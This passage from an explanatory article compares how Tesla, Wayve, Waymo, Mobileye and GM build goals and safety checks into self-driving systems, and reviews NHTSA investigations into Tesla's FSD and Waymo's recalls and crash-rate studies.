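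The world model could also support reinforcement learning. Elluswamy suggests letting the car drive in it for a very long time and checking that it never hits anything. His post also mentions the aim of superhuman performance. Imitation can remove people's occasional lapses, but improving on human driving beyond that requires a measure of good driving that does not come from copying people. Avoiding collisions is one such measure, though it would not rule out rolling stops.

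### Where each company states its goals

All five companies state goals, but at different stages. The table summarises each company's own description of its design. None of these descriptions includes a test comparing the design with a rival's.

| Company | What the network learns to produce | Where people state a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Steering and acceleration | Choice of clips, stop-sign training, choice of test scenes |
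| Wayve | Driving decisions | Definition of a safe path |
| Waymo | Proposed paths | Physical limits and traffic laws in a separate check; standards for grading drives |
| Mobileye | Parts of a larger system, such as recognition | Safe-distance rules, limits on acceptable risk |
| GM | Proposed paths | Limits on each path; rewards and penalties in training |

Tesla states its goals mostly before training, when its engineers select the recordings, and after it, when they compare new versions on a set of scenes they have built. Elluswamy says a random sample would be mostly dull motorway driving, so the team has to choose a balanced set by hand. If that set contains no school zones, a version that speeds past schools can look like an improvement.

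According to Reuters, Wayve's system produces a "safety map" of the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths through it. Wayve's engineers have to choose the criterion that separates safe paths from unsafe ones, whether they base it on a formula, labelled examples or simulated collisions. Nissan plans to use the system in a van by March 2028 but is still assessing it. Its technology chief called the system the most advanced but said it was difficult to see how it makes decisions.

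Waymo describes two components that encode stated goals. One is an independent validation layer in the car, which checks every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic laws and intervenes if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. It works like the runtime monitors described earlier, except that it is itself "AI-based" and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. A proof about a simple formula would therefore not automatically cover it.

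The other component, which Waymo calls the Critic, checks millions of miles of real driving each week and tens of billions of simulated miles for undesirable behaviour. It assesses safety, legal compliance, smoothness of turns and comfort of braking. In effect, the Critic attaches outcome labels to recordings on a scale human raters could not manage. Waymo's staff review only the most complex cases, but the company still has to choose the standards the Critic applies.

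Mobileye combines three components, which it calls primary, guardian and fallback. The primary gives an answer, such as where the lane runs, and the guardian judges whether that answer is acceptable. If it is, the car uses it, and otherwise the car uses the fallback's answer. A wrong result requires at least two of the three to fail. If each fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of a wrong result is

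$$p^2 + 2p^2(1-p) \approx 3p^2.$$

If each component failed once per 1,000 decisions, the car would go wrong about three times per million decisions. But components that learned from the same recordings may fail together, which would reduce the benefit. The guardian also needs a standard for what is acceptable. For following another car, that standard can be Mobileye's safe-distance rule.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) set two requirements for the system as a whole in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*. It must go at least as long between failures as human drivers do, and it must avoid unreasonable risks. They consider the first requirement too weak alone because human statistics include drunk and distracted drivers. The second requires the company to disclose where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk.

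GM's plan uses stated goals both in training and on the road. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes one large network that learns from recorded paths, as an end-to-end system does, but also outputs a readable map and a list of nearby objects. During training, engineers use these outputs to reward progress and safety and to penalise collisions and crossing road boundaries. In the car, "guardrails" limit the proposed path according to physics, drivable space and safety margins.

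Agarwal, who directs GM's onboard autonomy work, argues that guardrails around an ordinary end-to-end network would make it safer but no easier to understand. The readable outputs are supposed to let engineers tell whether the car missed a cyclist or saw the cyclist and chose badly. This is plausible, but the article reports no measurements. Tesla's network can produce similar outputs, so the clearest difference between the two designs is that GM's guardrails, according to GM, act on the path itself.

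### Complaints about Tesla's system

In October 2025 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into whether FSD breaks traffic laws. It covers about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Drivers using FSD must watch the road and remain responsible, so NHTSA is also examining whether they had enough warning to intervene.

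The reports mostly describe two kinds of behaviour. In 18 complaints and one media report, a car failed to stop fully or stay stopped at a red light, or misread the light. Companies must also report certain crashes to NHTSA, and six of those reports describe cars that entered a junction on red and then crashed, causing injuries in four cases. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem there. The other reports describe cars that entered, or tried to enter, lanes for oncoming traffic, in some cases despite wrong-way signs.

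Complaints had risen from 44 to 62 by December 2025, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). In the letter, NHTSA asks Tesla how many miles its cars have driven with FSD engaged. Without that mileage, nobody can calculate a complaint rate or compare it with the rate for human drivers. Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that NHTSA extended Tesla's deadline to 23 February 2026. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to take over at any time.

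Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported in April that NHTSA and Tesla had held several meetings about the traffic violations. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result since. In March it upgraded a separate investigation, into how FSD performs in poor visibility, to the stage that usually precedes a recall. NHTSA lists nine crashes in that investigation, one of them fatal.

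The complaints are allegations and the investigation is still open, so neither establishes that the cars are defective. The files also don't show that imitation caused the behaviour. The investigation covers older versions of FSD as well as new ones, and Fortune reports that Tesla didn't replace its hand-written code for city driving until 2024, or for motorways until September that year. Some of the cars that drove into a junction on red had apparently stopped completely first. Few human drivers stop at a red light and then drive through it, so these cars seem more likely to have misread the signal than to have copied a habit.

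Tesla's answers could help to separate these causes. For every crash, NHTSA asked what the system had detected, whether the detection was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. A car that mistook a red light for green would have a recognition problem, while a car that identified the red light correctly and still planned to drive through it would have learned the wrong behavior.

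NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a newer case, a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, a fleet of about 1,000 cars, have been speeding near schools. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and NHTSA counts four incidents and no crashes. The agency opened the file on 9 October 2026 to decide whether to investigate. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* gives the deadline for that decision as about 21 January 2027.

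If the allegation is correct, the cars may have missed the signs, failed to work out that the lower limit was in force, or learned from drivers who ignored it. A hand-written rule to obey the speed limit would fix only the third problem, because the rule needs the correct limit as an input.

### Waymo's recalls and crash rates

Waymo's cars have also failed, even though the company checks their plans against stated limits. After the December 2025 recall over stopped school buses, Waymo issued others in 2026 over how its cars behaved at flooded lanes and in freeway construction zones. A recall is stronger evidence than a complaint because the manufacturer itself reports the problem to the regulator. Software recalls are usually fixed with an update.

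The recalls don't show whether a learned part, a stated rule or the link between them was at fault. A rule against driving into deep water works only if the car can judge the depth, and a rule about closed lanes works only if the car can recognise a closure marked by a few cones. The flooded lanes also partly support Elluswamy's argument about the puddle, since a company with stated limits, detailed maps and several kinds of sensor still had trouble with water on the road.

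Waymo's crash rates are the best evidence so far that a car with both learned and stated parts can be safer than human drivers. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, compared the company's crash rates with those of human drivers. They used the crashes Waymo had reported to NHTSA over 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They based the human rate on police records from the same areas, adjusting for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most and for injury crashes that human drivers never report. They counted crashes regardless of fault.

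| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 85% lower |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 92% lower |
| Injury to a cyclist | 82% lower |

The authors work for the company they assessed, but the study was peer-reviewed, and NHTSA publishes the crash reports, so outsiders can check them. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims instead of police records. Over 25.3 million miles, it found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Errors in police reporting could not explain that result, but this study was not independent of Waymo either.

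Kusano and colleagues covered only ordinary streets, so their comparison doesn't apply to freeway construction zones. Waymo has now driven more than 200 million miles. Human drivers would cause about two deaths over that distance at the national rate. Even if there had been no deaths in Waymo's driving, the distance would fall short of the 272 million miles that the rule of three requires.

The figures also can't show how much Waymo's stated limits contribute. Its cars differ from Tesla's in sensors, maps and operating areas, and most Teslas have a person behind the wheel who can prevent a crash. A fair test would compare the same network on the same roads with and without the limits. The closest published result is Gao and colleagues' simulation, in which removing one hand-written speed rule led to many more front collisions.
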